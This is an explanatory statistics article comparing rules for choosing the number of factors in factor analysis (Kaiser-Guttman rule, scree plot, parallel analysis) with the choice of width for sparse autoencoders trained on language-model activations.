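# Choosing the number of factors in factor analysis and the width of a sparse autoencoder

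## Factors, latents and the choice of how many

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains the correlations among many measured variables with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called common factors. Charles Spearman introduced it in 1904 to study a general ability behind test scores, and Louis Thurstone and others later extended it to several factors. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), a much more recent tool, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger network, such as a language model. It rewrites that activity as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. In both methods, the user must choose the number of hidden variables before learning what they are. Neither field has settled whether that number is a fact about the data, depends on the purpose of the analysis, or is a product of the method.

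A psychologist who chooses the number of factors is also choosing how many abilities to report, and a classic data set shows how hard that choice can be. The data, from a study Holzinger and Swineford published in 1939, are the scores of 145 seventh- and eighth-grade children in a Chicago suburb on 24 tests, including paragraph comprehension, speeded addition, memory for words and the completion of number series. Harry Harman later printed both a four-factor and a five-factor solution in his textbook, according to R Documentation's *holzinger.swineford*, and the sample code in R Documentation's *Harman Example 7.4* fits one to five factors in turn. Under one criterion in Personality Project's *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, a textbook chapter, the best number of factors is the one with the lowest score. The scores for these tests are 0.0175 at three factors and 0.0174 at four,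 so three is hard to rule out as well.

Researchers using SAEs choose from a wider range. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models. At four layers of each model, they trained SAEs with roughly 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and one million latents on the same activations. A latent is one hidden unit of the SAE together with the direction it adds to the output, and the number of latents is the SAE's width. The instructions on *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, Google's download page for one of these models, generally recommend a width of 64,000 or 256,000. They also suggest browsing a website to get a feel for the latents that appear at each width, which is reasonable advice but doesn't provide a rule for choosing one.

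### The common factor model

Factor analysis starts from p measured variables, each standardised to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, writes the model as

x = Λξ + ε

where x is the vector of one person's p scores, ξ is the vector of that person's values on m common factors, and ε holds p remainders, one for each variable, known as unique factors. Λ is a table with p rows and m columns. Its entry in row j and column k is the loading of variable j on factor k, the weight with which the factor contributes to the variable.

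Nobody observes ξ, so the analyst cannot fit this equation as an ordinary regression. What the analyst does have is R, the p × p matrix of correlations among the variables. If the common factors are independent of the remainders, the equation implies

R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

Here Φ is the m × m matrix of correlations among the factors, Λᵀ is Λ with its rows and columns exchanged, and Ψ is a p × p matrix that holds the variance of each unique factor. In exploratory work, every off-diagonal entry of Ψ is zero, so Ψ adds nothing to the correlation between two different variables, and the common factors must explain all of it.

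The Personality Project chapter builds a one-factor example from six variables with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation between any two variables is the product of their loadings, so the six loadings reproduce all fifteen correlations, from 0.72 for the first two variables to 0.20 for the last two. A variable's communality, the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, is the square of its loading. It is 0.81 for the first variable, which leaves 0.19 for Ψ, and 0.16 for the sixth. Preacher and MacCallum (2003), in *Repairing Tom Swift’s Electric Factor Analysis Machine*, divide the remaining variance into systematic variance specific to one variable and measurement error.

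### Components and eigenvalues

Principal component analysis looks so similar to factor analysis that applied researchers often use the two names interchangeably, as Preacher and MacCallum complain. A common factor is an unobserved variable that helps to produce the scores, whereas a principal component is a weighted sum of the scores and can be computed exactly from them. The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance when the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among such sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on up to the p-th.

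The variance of each component is an eigenvalue of R. An eigenvalue is a number e such that Rv = ev for some nonzero vector v, which means that R only rescales v. The entries of v are the component's weights. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix sum to p, because each standardised variable contributes a variance of 1 and the components only redistribute the total. In the six-variable example, they are 3.16, 0.82, 0.72, 0.59, 0.44 and 0.26, which sum to 6 apart from rounding. Six uncorrelated variables would have six eigenvalues of exactly 1 in the population, and values scattered around 1 in a sample.

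In the same example, one common factor recovers all fifteen correlations exactly, but one principal component gives 0.30 for the last pair instead of 0.20. The component is less accurate because it must also account for the 1s on the diagonal of R, which include the unique variance. Component loadings also depend on which other variables are included. In a second example in the Personality Project chapter, adding two variables to a set of six leaves the factor loadings of the original six unchanged but lowers several of their component loadings, one of them from 0.88 to 0.85.

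Eigenvalues nevertheless matter a great deal for choosing the number of factors. If an analyst could observe ΛΦΛᵀ directly, they could count its positive eigenvalues, since it has exactly m of them. In the one-factor example, the only positive eigenvalue is 2.71, the sum of the six communalities. In general, according to Brandenburg (2024) in *Factor retention in ordered categorical variables*, the k-th largest eigenvalue of ΛΦΛᵀ is the communality that the model gains by keeping a k-th factor. But the analyst has only a sample estimate of R, which also includes unique variance and sampling error. All six eigenvalues in the example are positive, so the analyst has to decide which are large enough to represent a factor. Brandenburg notes that researchers have reached no consensus on how to do this, despite a steady supply of new methods over the past decade.

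Even with m fixed, the factors are not unique. *FactorFlow* (2026) explains that multiplying Λ by a rotation matrix gives different loadings that imply the same correlations. Analysts choose among the infinitely many rotations for ease of interpretation, usually preferring one in which each variable loads heavily on few factors.

### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes in a vector x of d numbers, the activations of one layer of a network on one piece of input, and tries to rebuild it. In the general form that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give, the encoder and decoder are

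f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W_enc, adds a constant vector b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero and leaves none negative. The output f(x) is a list of M numbers, one for each latent. A latent is active on an input if its number is above zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, a column of W_dec, then adds up the scaled directions and a constant vector b_dec. The sum x̂ is the reconstruction.

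Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty S that grows as the code f(x) becomes less sparse, and the coefficient λ sets how much weight sparsity gets relative to accuracy. Designs differ in the penalty. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) penalised the sum of the latents' activations. McDougall and colleagues counted the active latents and penalised departures from a target count, with targets between 10 and 150 for SAEs of up to a million latents. The average number of latents active on one input is called L0, so the builder of such an SAE chooses both the width and L0, and either choice can change what the latents represent.

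### Superposition

Researchers make M larger than d because a layer may represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property such as "this text is in French". This is the superposition hypothesis. Under it, each feature has its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons, and any one neuron takes part in many of these combinations. That would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things, although interpretability researchers at first hoped each would stand for one. In a small language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

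A space of d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to one another, so with more than d features, some directions overlap. Reading off one feature then also picks up part of any overlapping feature present on the same input. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call this interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. It remains tolerable because most features are absent from most inputs.

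The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is usually zero and otherwise positive, and the network stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one, so that h = f₁ − f₂. Replacing negative values of h with zero recovers f₁, and doing the same to −h recovers f₂. This fails only when both features are present, which is rare if each is rare. Shi and colleagues report that the share of variance that a decoder of this kind leaves unexplained approaches zero as the features become sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

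An SAE has to recover M latent strengths from the d numbers in an activation vector. When M exceeds d, many different combinations of latents can produce the same vector, so the strengths cannot be determined without a further condition. Requiring nearly all the strengths to be zero makes recovery possible, and Bricken and colleagues connect this to compressed sensing, the branch of signal processing that recovers long sparse signals from few measurements.

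Neurons with mixed responses are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found neurons that responded to several unrelated things. Shi and colleagues add that even features at right angles to each other will look mixed in individual neurons if their directions don't line up with the neurons' axes. Even if we accept superposition, we learn only that M should exceed d, not by how much. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents, and did most of their detailed analysis on one with 4,096.

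### Reducing, expanding and choosing first

Factor analysis reduces p variables to m < p common factors, while an SAE expands d dimensions to M > d latents. The factor analyst wants few factors in total, whereas the SAE builder accepts a very large number of latents as long as each input needs only a few of them. The classical counting rules do not carry over directly to SAEs, because a layer with d dimensions has only d eigenvalues to count.

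I would not lean too hard on the contrast, though.

 

Peeters describes the factor model as a linear autoencoder and points out that it has m + p hidden variables behind only p measurements if the unique factors are counted too. According to a footnote in the Personality Project chapter, Raymond Cattell, as well as Robert MacCallum and colleagues, went further and held that real data come from many more factors than there are variables, though the analyst can still hope to estimate the major ones. On that view, "four factors" for the 24 tests counts only the influences strong enough to be worth keeping and leaves out an unknown number of minor factors.

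The correlations at least set an upper limit on m. Twenty-four tests have 276 distinct correlations, and by the parameter count in the same chapter, a model with 18 factors would have more free loadings than that. An SAE has no such limit, and its builder can keep adding latents until the computing budget runs out.

In both methods, the analyst has to choose the number of units before there are any to interpret. A common way of fitting the factor model starts with a guess at each variable's communality, extracts m factors, recomputes the communalities from the loadings, and repeats until they stop changing. The analyst has to supply m at the start. Peeters also lists a known m among the assumptions under which the data determine the loadings.

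Changing m can change what the factors are named as well as how many there are. Preacher and MacCallum retell a 1967 cautionary tale by J. Scott Armstrong, in which an analyst called Tom Swift measures 63 metal boxes in 11 ways. All 11 measurements depend on five quantities: thickness, width, length, density and cost per pound. When Swift keeps three components, he names them compactness, intensity and shortness. When he keeps four, he names them thickness, width, length and intensity, and density and cost per pound still share a single component. Armstrong took this as a failure to find the true five factors. Preacher and MacCallum blame Swift's methods, starting with his use of components instead of factors. They also dispute that there were five common factors to find, because only one measurement was an indicator of cost per pound, and a hidden variable that affects a single measurement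 is not a common factor.

An SAE's width fixes the shape of its encoder and decoder matrices before training, so trying another width usually means training another SAE. Leask and colleagues use the term "canonical units" for a unique and complete set of indivisible features. If a network had such a set, the right width would be the size of that set. They doubt that SAEs find one, partly because of feature splitting, in which several more specific latents in a wider SAE replace one latent of a narrower SAE. They call the choice of width subjective and advise researchers to try several widths and see which best suits the task.

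## The eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule and the scree plot

SAE builders have to choose a width themselves, but factor analysts can let their software choose the number of factors. By default, many statistics packages, including SPSS and SAS, keep one factor for each eigenvalue of the correlation matrix above 1 (Braeken and van Assen, 2017, *An empirical Kaiser criterion*). The informal argument for this rule is that a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single standardised variable, so it is a poor summary of several. In the six-variable example above, only the first eigenvalue, 3.16, is greater than 1, so the rule correctly keeps one factor.

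Psychologists call this rule the Kaiser criterion or the Kaiser-Guttman rule, after Henry Kaiser and Louis Guttman. Each proved a result about an eigenvalue cutoff of 1, but neither proved that the rule gives the number of factors.

### Guttman's lower bound

Guttman (1954) proved in *Some Necessary Conditions for Common-Factor Analysis* that if s eigenvalues of the population correlation matrix are at least 1, reproducing its correlations takes at least s common factors. The population correlation matrix is the one an analyst would get by testing an unlimited number of people.

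The theorem holds because each unique variance is below 1, as long as every variable shares something with the factors. The part of R due to the m common factors, ΛΦΛᵀ, has only m positive eigenvalues, so there are p − m independent weighted sums of the variables to which the common factors contribute nothing. If the squared weights add up to 1, the variance of such a sum is a weighted average of the unique variances, so it is also below 1. Now suppose that more than m eigenvalues of R were 1 or larger. Their eigenvectors would give more than m independent weighted sums, and any combination of these whose squared weights add up to 1 would have a variance of at least 1. Since p variables allow only p independent sums, some weighted sum could be formed from either group, and its variance would have to be both below 1 and at least 1, which is impossible.

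The theorem gives a minimum and no maximum. A real factor can have an eigenvalue below 1, and the argument would still hold.

Guttman also found two better lower bounds. Both replace the 1s on the diagonal of R with a low estimate of each variable's communality and then count the eigenvalues that aren't negative. The best of the three bounds uses the squared multiple correlation, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables can predict. It is always at least as close as the other two to the smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations exactly, so an analyst who wants that number should prefer it.

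Kaiser tried the best bound on real data, and it nearly always gave more than half as many factors as there were variables. He described this as "not a very delightful result", according to Lance, Butts and Michels (2006), in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*. Johnston (1970), in *Empirical statistical sampling distributions of some indices of the number of factors*, simulated 15 variables with five major factors. The best bound averaged 9.72, and the count of eigenvalues above 1 averaged 4.96. Guttman's theorem is about all the factors, but psychologists wanted to count the major ones, so the weakest of the three bounds became popular because it gave small numbers.

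### Kaiser's reliability argument

Kaiser's own argument, from 1960, concerns reliability, the share of a score's variance that is not error. Researchers often estimate the reliability of a total score with coefficient alpha. For k items, UCLA's *My Coefficient* gives the formula as

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total)

Alpha is positive when the items tend to rise and fall together, because the variance of their total is then larger than the sum of their separate variances. It is negative if they tend to cancel out, which makes the variance of the total smaller than that sum. The share of variance that alpha estimates can't be negative, but the estimate has no lower limit.

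A principal component is also a total. Its items are the p standardised variables, each multiplied by its weight, so the variance of each item is the square of a weight. Those squares add up to 1, and the variance of the total is the eigenvalue e. The formula becomes

α = p/(p − 1) × (1 − 1/e)

Alpha is positive if e is above 1, zero if e is 1, and negative if e is below 1. In the six-variable example, the first component has an alpha of 0.82, and the second has an eigenvalue of 0.82 and an alpha of −0.26. In *Coefficient Alpha for a Principal Component and the Kaiser-Guttman Rule*, Kaiser (1991) recalls deriving the formula in 1957. He concluded that analysts should discard any component with negative reliability.

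Norman Cliff objected in 1988 that Kaiser had misapplied the formula. As Kanyongo (2006) summarises the objection in *The Influence of Reliability on Four Rules*, a component's reliability depends on the reliability of the measurements and cannot be deduced from the size of an eigenvalue. Suppose that 10% of the variance of each of the six variables is measurement error, independent across variables. Every component then has an error variance of 0.1. The reliability of the second component is therefore 1 − 0.1/0.82, or 0.88, instead of −0.26. Even the last component, with an eigenvalue of 0.26, has a reliability of 0.62.

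Kaiser (1992) replied in *On Cliff's Formula, the Kaiser-Guttman Rule, and the Number of Factors*, accepting both formulas and attributing their difference to what each man counted as error. Cliff considered error within an attribute, such as the difference between two measurements of the same person's height, while Kaiser considered error between attributes. Kaiser assumed that the variables in a study are a few of the many that could have measured the same thing, so a total is unreliable if those few have little in common.

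Kaiser added that Cliff's formula would be useless for counting factors. If measurements are perfectly accurate, as physical ones nearly are, the formula makes every component perfectly reliable, however small its eigenvalue. This is correct but does little to support the rule, because it shows only that reliability in Cliff's sense can't tell an analyst how many factors to keep, not that alpha can. For evidence that alpha can, Kaiser turned to experience. He said the rule often gave the "right" number, by which he meant the number that the grandmasters of factor analysis would subjectively choose. He also thought it gave too many factors about as often as too few. By then the rule had become a quick way to imitate experts, and its mathematical justification mattered less.

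### From lower bound to default setting

Lance and colleagues describe how the two arguments came to support each other. Guttman's theorem seemed to make the rule cautious, since the true number of factors could not be lower than the rule's count, and Kaiser's formula gave the same threshold. But the theorem concerns how many common factors a population requires, while the formula concerns the internal consistency of a component's variables. They share the number 1 because both compare an eigenvalue with the variance of one standardised variable. Neither result justifies replacing "at least s factors" with "s factors".

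Researchers also applied the rule to samples, although it was derived for population matrices. In a sample, the number of eigenvalues greater than one isn't a lower bound on the number of factors. In *Evaluation of factor analytic research procedures by means of simulated correlation matrices* (1969), Tucker, Koopman and Linn warned that theorems of this kind are strictly true only for correlations constructed from the factor model, and questioned their relevance to observed data.

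The rule spread anyway and became part of a package that the psychologist Chet Harris called "Little Jiffy", according to slides from the Psychometric Society (2016): extract principal components, keep those with eigenvalues above 1, and apply a standard rotation called varimax. Preacher and MacCallum warn that this package can seriously damage the results. Lance and colleagues found it paradoxical that software companies made the rule their default while simulation studies were producing more and more evidence against it. Of the 22 articles citing Kaiser's 1960 paper that they could read in full, 19 cited it in support of the rule and three mentioned its shortcomings. They also report a survey of 142 factor analyses in two management journals from the 1990s, a quarter of which relied on the rule alone.

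### Factors among unrelated variables

Suppose a researcher gives 25 unrelated tests to 100 people. There are no common factors, so all 25 population eigenvalues are 1. In the sample, some tests will correlate slightly by chance. The first component is the combination of tests that captures the most variance, so these chance correlations raise its eigenvalue well above 1, while other eigenvalues fall below 1.

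Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of matrices filled with random numbers, gives the size of this effect. For p unrelated variables and n people, the sample eigenvalues range from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². These limits become exact as p and n grow with their ratio held constant, and Braeken and van Assen report that they are good approximations even in small data sets and for variables that aren't normally distributed. Here p/n is 0.25, so the eigenvalues range from 0.25 to 2.25. They follow the Marčenko–Pastur distribution, which puts about 45% of them above 1, or about eleven of the 25, so the rule finds about eleven factors when there are none.

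Testing more people doesn't fix this. With 2,500 people, the range narrows to between 0.81 and 1.21, but about twelve eigenvalues still exceed 1. The rule counts an eigenvalue of 1.02 the same as an eigenvalue of 3.

Real data usually contain some factors, which makes the problem smaller. Strong factors take up a large part of the total variance, and the remaining eigenvalues then start from a lower average. Braeken and van Assen simulated 2,000 samples of 100 people, with two uncorrelated factors and four variables for each. With loadings of 0.8, the third eigenvalue was 0.36 in the population and averaged 0.51 in the samples, still far below 1. With loadings of 0.4, it was 0.84 in the population and averaged 1.10 in the samples, enough for the rule to count a third factor. They repeated the weaker case with a correlation of 0.6 between the two factors:

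| Average sample eigenvalue (loadings 0.4, 100 people) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated factors | 1.71 | 1.42 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Two factors correlated at 0.6 | 1.94 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

On these averages, the rule would keep three factors in both cases.

The eigenvalue-greater-than-one rule is especially unreliable for long questionnaires, because the more variables there are, the smaller the share of the total variance a factor must explain to be kept. *Finding the magic number*, an article from the British Psychological Society, explains that an eigenvalue of 1 is 10% of the total variance with ten variables but only 5% with twenty.

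### A factor with an eigenvalue below one

The rule can also miss a factor, even with unlimited data. Take two common factors with a correlation of 0.8, and three variables for each, all with loadings of 0.5. Two variables of the same factor correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two variables of different factors correlate at 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20. The first component is the sum of all six variables, and the second is the difference between the two groups of three. Their eigenvalues are

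e₁ = 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.20 = 2.1

e₂ = 1 + 2 × 0.25 − 3 × 0.20 = 0.9

The other four eigenvalues are 0.75 each, which brings the total to 6. Only one eigenvalue exceeds 1, so the rule gives one factor. This is consistent with Guttman's theorem, which gives only a lower bound on the number of factors, here two.

The number of factors the rule finds depends on how many variables the researcher included. With J variables for each factor, a loading of a and a factor correlation of φ, the second eigenvalue is 1 + (J − 1)a² − Jφa². It exceeds 1 only if J is greater than 1/(1 − φ), whatever the loading is. For a correlation of 0.8, J must be more than five. If the researcher writes three more questions of the same kind for each factor, the second eigenvalue rises to 1.05 and the rule finds two factors, although the factors have not changed. Browne (1967) proved in *A Note on Lower Bounds for the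 Number of Common Factors* that adding variables can never lower Guttman's bounds.

Kaiser's reliability argument gives the wrong answer here too. The second component has an alpha of −0.13, so he would discard it. But researchers seldom interpret components before rotating them. Ten Berge and Hofstee (1999), in *Coefficients alpha and reliabilities of unrotated and rotated components*, start from Kaiser's own result that orthogonal rotation leaves the sum of the components' alphas unchanged. If we rescale the two components to equal variance and rotate them by 45 degrees, each new component draws mainly on one group of three variables and has an alpha of 0.25. That is very low, but the negative value has disappeared without any change in the data or the number of components.

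Whether one factor is enough depends on what the researcher wants. The second factor contributes only 0.15 of the total communality of 1.5, so a researcher who needs a general summary of the six variables loses little by ignoring it. But a researcher studying whether two traits that often go together, such as anxiety and depression, are distinct would miss the difference between them.

### The empirical Kaiser criterion

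Braeken and van Assen keep the idea of a threshold but let it depend on the data. Under their empirical Kaiser criterion, the j-th eigenvalue must exceed

max{ (p − e₁ − … − eⱼ₋₁)/(p − j + 1) × (1 + √(p/n))², 1 }

where e₁ to eⱼ₋₁ are the sample eigenvalues already counted. The analyst works down the list and stops at the first eigenvalue that fails.

For the first eigenvalue, the fraction is p/p = 1, so the threshold is the upper limit for unrelated variables. For later ones, the fraction is the average variance left for each remaining component. If the first factor is large, the remaining eigenvalues have to be small, so the threshold for the second should take the first into account. The "max" means that the threshold never drops below 1.

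In the example of 25 unrelated tests and 100 people, the first threshold is 2.25. The largest sample eigenvalue will usually fall a little below this theoretical limit, so the analyst correctly keeps no factors. In an unlucky sample, it might reach 2.30. The analyst would then keep one false factor, which is still much better than keeping eleven, and compare the second eigenvalue with (25 − 2.30)/24 × 2.25, or 2.13.

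Braeken and van Assen designed the criterion for short questionnaires that measure several correlated traits. Their main illustration has a sample of 200 people and four factors that correlate at 0.6, each with five variables with loadings of 0.564. The first threshold is 1.73. The later thresholds are lower because they subtract the variance already accounted for by the first eigenvalue, so the criterion finds all four factors. Parallel analysis, which compares each eigenvalue with those from random data, finds only one.

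The same example also shows why the criterion has a minimum of 1. Two pairs of variables have extra correlations of the kind that similar wording produces. In the population, the sampling correction vanishes, so without the minimum any eigenvalue above the average of the remaining ones would count, and the criterion would find 14 factors. With the minimum, however, the threshold is always 1 when data are unlimited, so the criterion becomes the original rule and still finds only one of the two factors correlated at 0.8. Braeken and van Assen justify the minimum partly by Kaiser's claim that only a component with an eigenvalue above 1 has positive reliability, so anyone persuaded by Cliff has a reason to doubt the minimum.

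The criterion can also be too strict with weak factors. For eight variables and 100 people, the first threshold is 1.65. Applied to the average eigenvalues in the table, the criterion keeps the first factor in both rows but rejects the second, whose eigenvalue is 1.42 against a threshold of 1.48 in one row and 1.26 against 1.42 in the other. The correct number of factors is two, but the new criterion keeps one and the original rule keeps three. However, four variables with loadings of 0.4 make a total score with a reliability of only 0.43. Braeken and van Assen designed their criterion to detect factors that give a reliability of at least 0.6, so it partly reflects their judgement about which factors are worth having.

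The upper limit of (1 + √(p/n))² comes from a theory of unrelated variables, and Braeken and van Assen knew of no useful theory for the case where real factors are present. The fraction in the formula is a reasonable but unproven adjustment for that case.

### The scree plot

In 1966, Raymond Cattell proposed choosing the number of factors from the shape of the whole list of eigenvalues instead of a fixed threshold. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. The line usually drops steeply and then levels off into a gentle, nearly straight slope, which Cattell called the scree, after the loose rock at the foot of a cliff. The analyst keeps the factors above the bend, or elbow.

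According to Johnston, this procedure assumes that the eigenvalues that reflect error lie on a straight line, which may slope, and that those of the major factors do not. The test is therefore meant to separate major factors from minor ones and from error, not to count every factor in the population.

In the six-variable example, the eigenvalues fall by 2.34 after the first and then by 0.10 to 0.18 at each step, so the elbow is obvious. The scree test can also succeed where the rule of one fails. For the two uncorrelated factors in the table, the first two drops are 0.29 and 0.32, and the next is 0.14, followed by drops of about 0.10. A reader looking for the bend would correctly keep two factors, while the rule of one would keep at least three because the third eigenvalue is 1.10.

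The plot is less helpful when the factors correlate at 0.6. Successive eigenvalues then drop by 0.68, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.11, and then by about 0.10 each time. The only clear bend comes after the first factor. The second factor's eigenvalue is slightly above the line formed by the later ones, but a reader could easily attribute the difference to chance. These figures are averages over 2,000 samples, so a plot from any single sample would be rougher. The elbow is hard to see because sampling error makes the small eigenvalues slope downward instead of lying flat, and a weak factor's eigenvalue is near the top of that slope.

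A scree plot can have more than one elbow. According to Johnston, Cattell noted that when there are few people for each variable, the lower part of the plot can break into two or three straight lines with different slopes. The analyst then has to decide which elbow separates the factors worth keeping from the rest. If the real influences on the data range from strong to barely detectable, there may be no single correct elbow.

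Readers of scree plots often disagree. Streiner (1998), in *Factors Affecting Reliability of Interpretations of Scree Plots*, gave ten plots to six experienced readers and 11 novices. He measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all readers agree on the number of factors in each plot and near 0 if the number they give hardly depends on the plot. For five plots of artificial data, it was 0.33 in both groups. For five plots of real data, it was 0.05 in one group and 0.00 in the other. The novices agreed slightly more than the experienced readers did, so experience doesn't seem to reduce the disagreement.

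Johnston had found even less agreement on artificial data. Five students read 100 plots at each of three sample sizes, and the reliability of their readings was between 0.05 and 0.07. *Inter-Rater Reliability of Scree Test and Mean Square Ratio Test* (1979) reports very low agreement from a study of the same design and advises inexperienced analysts to be wary. These numbers may exaggerate the problem, because all the plots came from one population with five major factors and there was little true difference between them. A reliability coefficient would then be low even if most readings were close to five. Streiner's result is more worrying because his plots came from several data sets.

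His plots also imitated computer output, in which the proportions of the two axes vary. Stretching an axis keeps a straight line straight but changes how sharp a bend looks. Readers may also see the number of factors they expect. Johnston points out that users can easily interpret the test to fit any hypothesis they already have. Agreement between two readers who share a theory would then be weak evidence about the data.

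One response is to let a computer find the elbow. A simple method calculates how much the drop before each eigenvalue exceeds the drop after it, and puts the elbow where this difference is largest. In the table, that is the third eigenvalue for the uncorrelated factors, so the method keeps two factors, and the second for the correlated factors, so it keeps one. Two people running the same program will always agree, but the program uses only the information in the plot. It also finds an elbow in every list of eigenvalues, including one from 25 unrelated tests, so the result is never zero factors.

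Other versions fit a straight line to the smaller eigenvalues and keep the eigenvalues that don't belong to it. The analyst then has to decide how far from the line an eigenvalue must be to be kept, which brings back the sort of threshold that Cattell had avoided. Simulation studies have tested several automated versions against other rules. *Non-Graphical Solutions for Cattell's Scree Test* reports one such study, and *A Comparison of Three Computational Procedures for Solving the Number of Factors* (Piccone, 2009) reports another, which compares a version called the standard error scree with parallel analysis and one other method.

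## Parallel analysis and the rules built on it

John Horn, a student of Cattell's, proposed comparing the real data's eigenvalues with those of random data instead of with 1 or a line on a plot. Later authors named the method parallel analysis. The analyst generates data with no factors but as many people and variables as the real data, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than chance alone would produce.

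Horn (1965), in *A rationale and test for the number of factors in factor analysis*, accepted Kaiser's cutoff of 1 for a population but corrected it for samples. Chance correlations raise the first eigenvalues of a sample above 1, as they did for the 25 unrelated tests. Horn estimated this excess from random numbers and subtracted it. If the largest eigenvalue of random data averages 1.4, the excess is 0.4, so the first eigenvalue of the real data must exceed 1.4 to count as a factor. In his example of 65 ability measures from 297 people, Kaiser's rule gave 16 factors and Horn's gave nine, according to a retrospective by his student John McArdle in Psychometrika (2016). McArdle adds that Horn saw the method as a temporary fix until others developed more formal procedures.

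### The procedure

1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of the same size with independent random numbers, usually from a normal distribution, and compute the eigenvalues of its correlation matrix.
3. Repeat the second step many times. Average the largest eigenvalues, then the second-largest, and so on.
4. Compare the first observed eigenvalue with the first average, the second with the second, and stop at the first one that is not larger. Keep the factors before it.

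Domenech Rodríguez, Reveles and colleagues (2022), in *Development of the awareness, skills, knowledge*, applied a version of this to a questionnaire on cultural competence. They had answers to 84 items from 204 adults, and generated 1,000 random data sets:

| Position | Observed eigenvalue | Random data, mean | Random data, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.51 | 2.58 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 5.34 | 2.45 | 2.54 |
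| 3 | 4.02 | 2.36 | 2.44 |
| 4 | 2.91 | 2.28 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 2.21 | 2.27 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 1.88 | 2.08 | 2.14 |

The tenth observed eigenvalue is 1.562, so the rule of one would keep at least ten factors, while Horn's averages would keep six. Domenech Rodríguez and colleagues used the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of the random eigenvalues exceed, and kept four. They had written the items to measure three things: awareness, knowledge and skills.

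Random matrix theory can replace the simulation. Its formula for the largest eigenvalue of unrelated variables, (1 + √(p/n))², gives 2.70 here, almost the same as the simulated 95th percentile for the first eigenvalue. *Deterministic parallel analysis* (Dobriban and Owen, 2017) uses the theory to compute a threshold, which is faster than simulation and gives the same answer every time.

### Mean or percentile

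If the data contain no factors, the first observed eigenvalue has the same distribution as the first eigenvalue of random data. It therefore exceeds the random average in about half of such data sets, and Horn's version then finds at least one false factor. Glorfeld recommended in 1995 using the 95th percentile instead of the average, which reduces the share of these data sets with a false factor to 5%.

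A stricter threshold also rejects more real factors. Debelak and Tran (2016) report in *Comparing the Effects of Different Smoothing Algorithms on the Assessment of Dimensionality* that earlier simulations favoured the percentile for uncorrelated factors and the mean for correlated ones, whose later eigenvalues tend to be small. Cho, Li and Bandalos, cited in *Risky Business*, found no clear support for the percentile. Achim (2017), in *Testing the number of required dimensions in exploratory factor analysis*, attributes the view that the mean keeps too many factors to simulations that included variables unrelated to any common factor. In his own simulations, which had no such variables, the mean almost never kept too many. The better threshold therefore depends on the structure of the data, which the analyst doesn't yet know.

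Before rounding, the observed eigenvalue of the sixth factor in the table is only 0.003 above the random mean. The distance between the mean and the 95th percentile implies that the sixth random eigenvalue has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so its average over 50 random data sets, the number Horn suggested, would have a standard error of about 0.005. With so few data sets, chance could determine whether the analyst keeps the factor. Generating more random data removes this source of chance variation, but another 204 people would still have given different observed eigenvalues. *Improving the Use of Parallel Analysis by Accounting for Sampling Variability* therefore proposes reporting the proportion of random samples that suggest each number of factors instead of a single number.

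### Full or reduced matrix

Horn used the full correlation matrix, with 1s on the diagonal, so his eigenvalues belong to principal components. Some analysts think a rule for common factors should consider only common variance. They form the reduced matrix by replacing each 1 with the variable's squared multiple correlation, as Guttman did for his best bound, and do the same for the random data.

The two versions behave differently in large samples. As the number of people grows, chance correlations shrink towards zero, so the random full matrix approaches a matrix with 1s on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and all its eigenvalues approach 1. In the random reduced matrix, the diagonal also shrinks towards zero because unrelated variables can't predict one another, so all the eigenvalues approach 0. For 25 variables, the first threshold on the reduced matrix is roughly 1.5 with 100 people,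 0.1 with 10,000 and 0.01 with a million. With a million people, a minor factor with an eigenvalue of only 0.05 would pass.

With unlimited data, parallel analysis on the full matrix becomes the rule of one. On the reduced matrix, it becomes the best of Guttman's lower bounds, with which Kaiser found more than half as many factors as variables. The one advantage of this low threshold is that it can detect the second of the two factors correlated at 0.8, whose eigenvalue is 0.9 in the full matrix and 0.03 in the reduced one. No threshold on these eigenvalues could admit that factor and exclude every trivial one, because a trivial factor can have an equally small eigenvalue.

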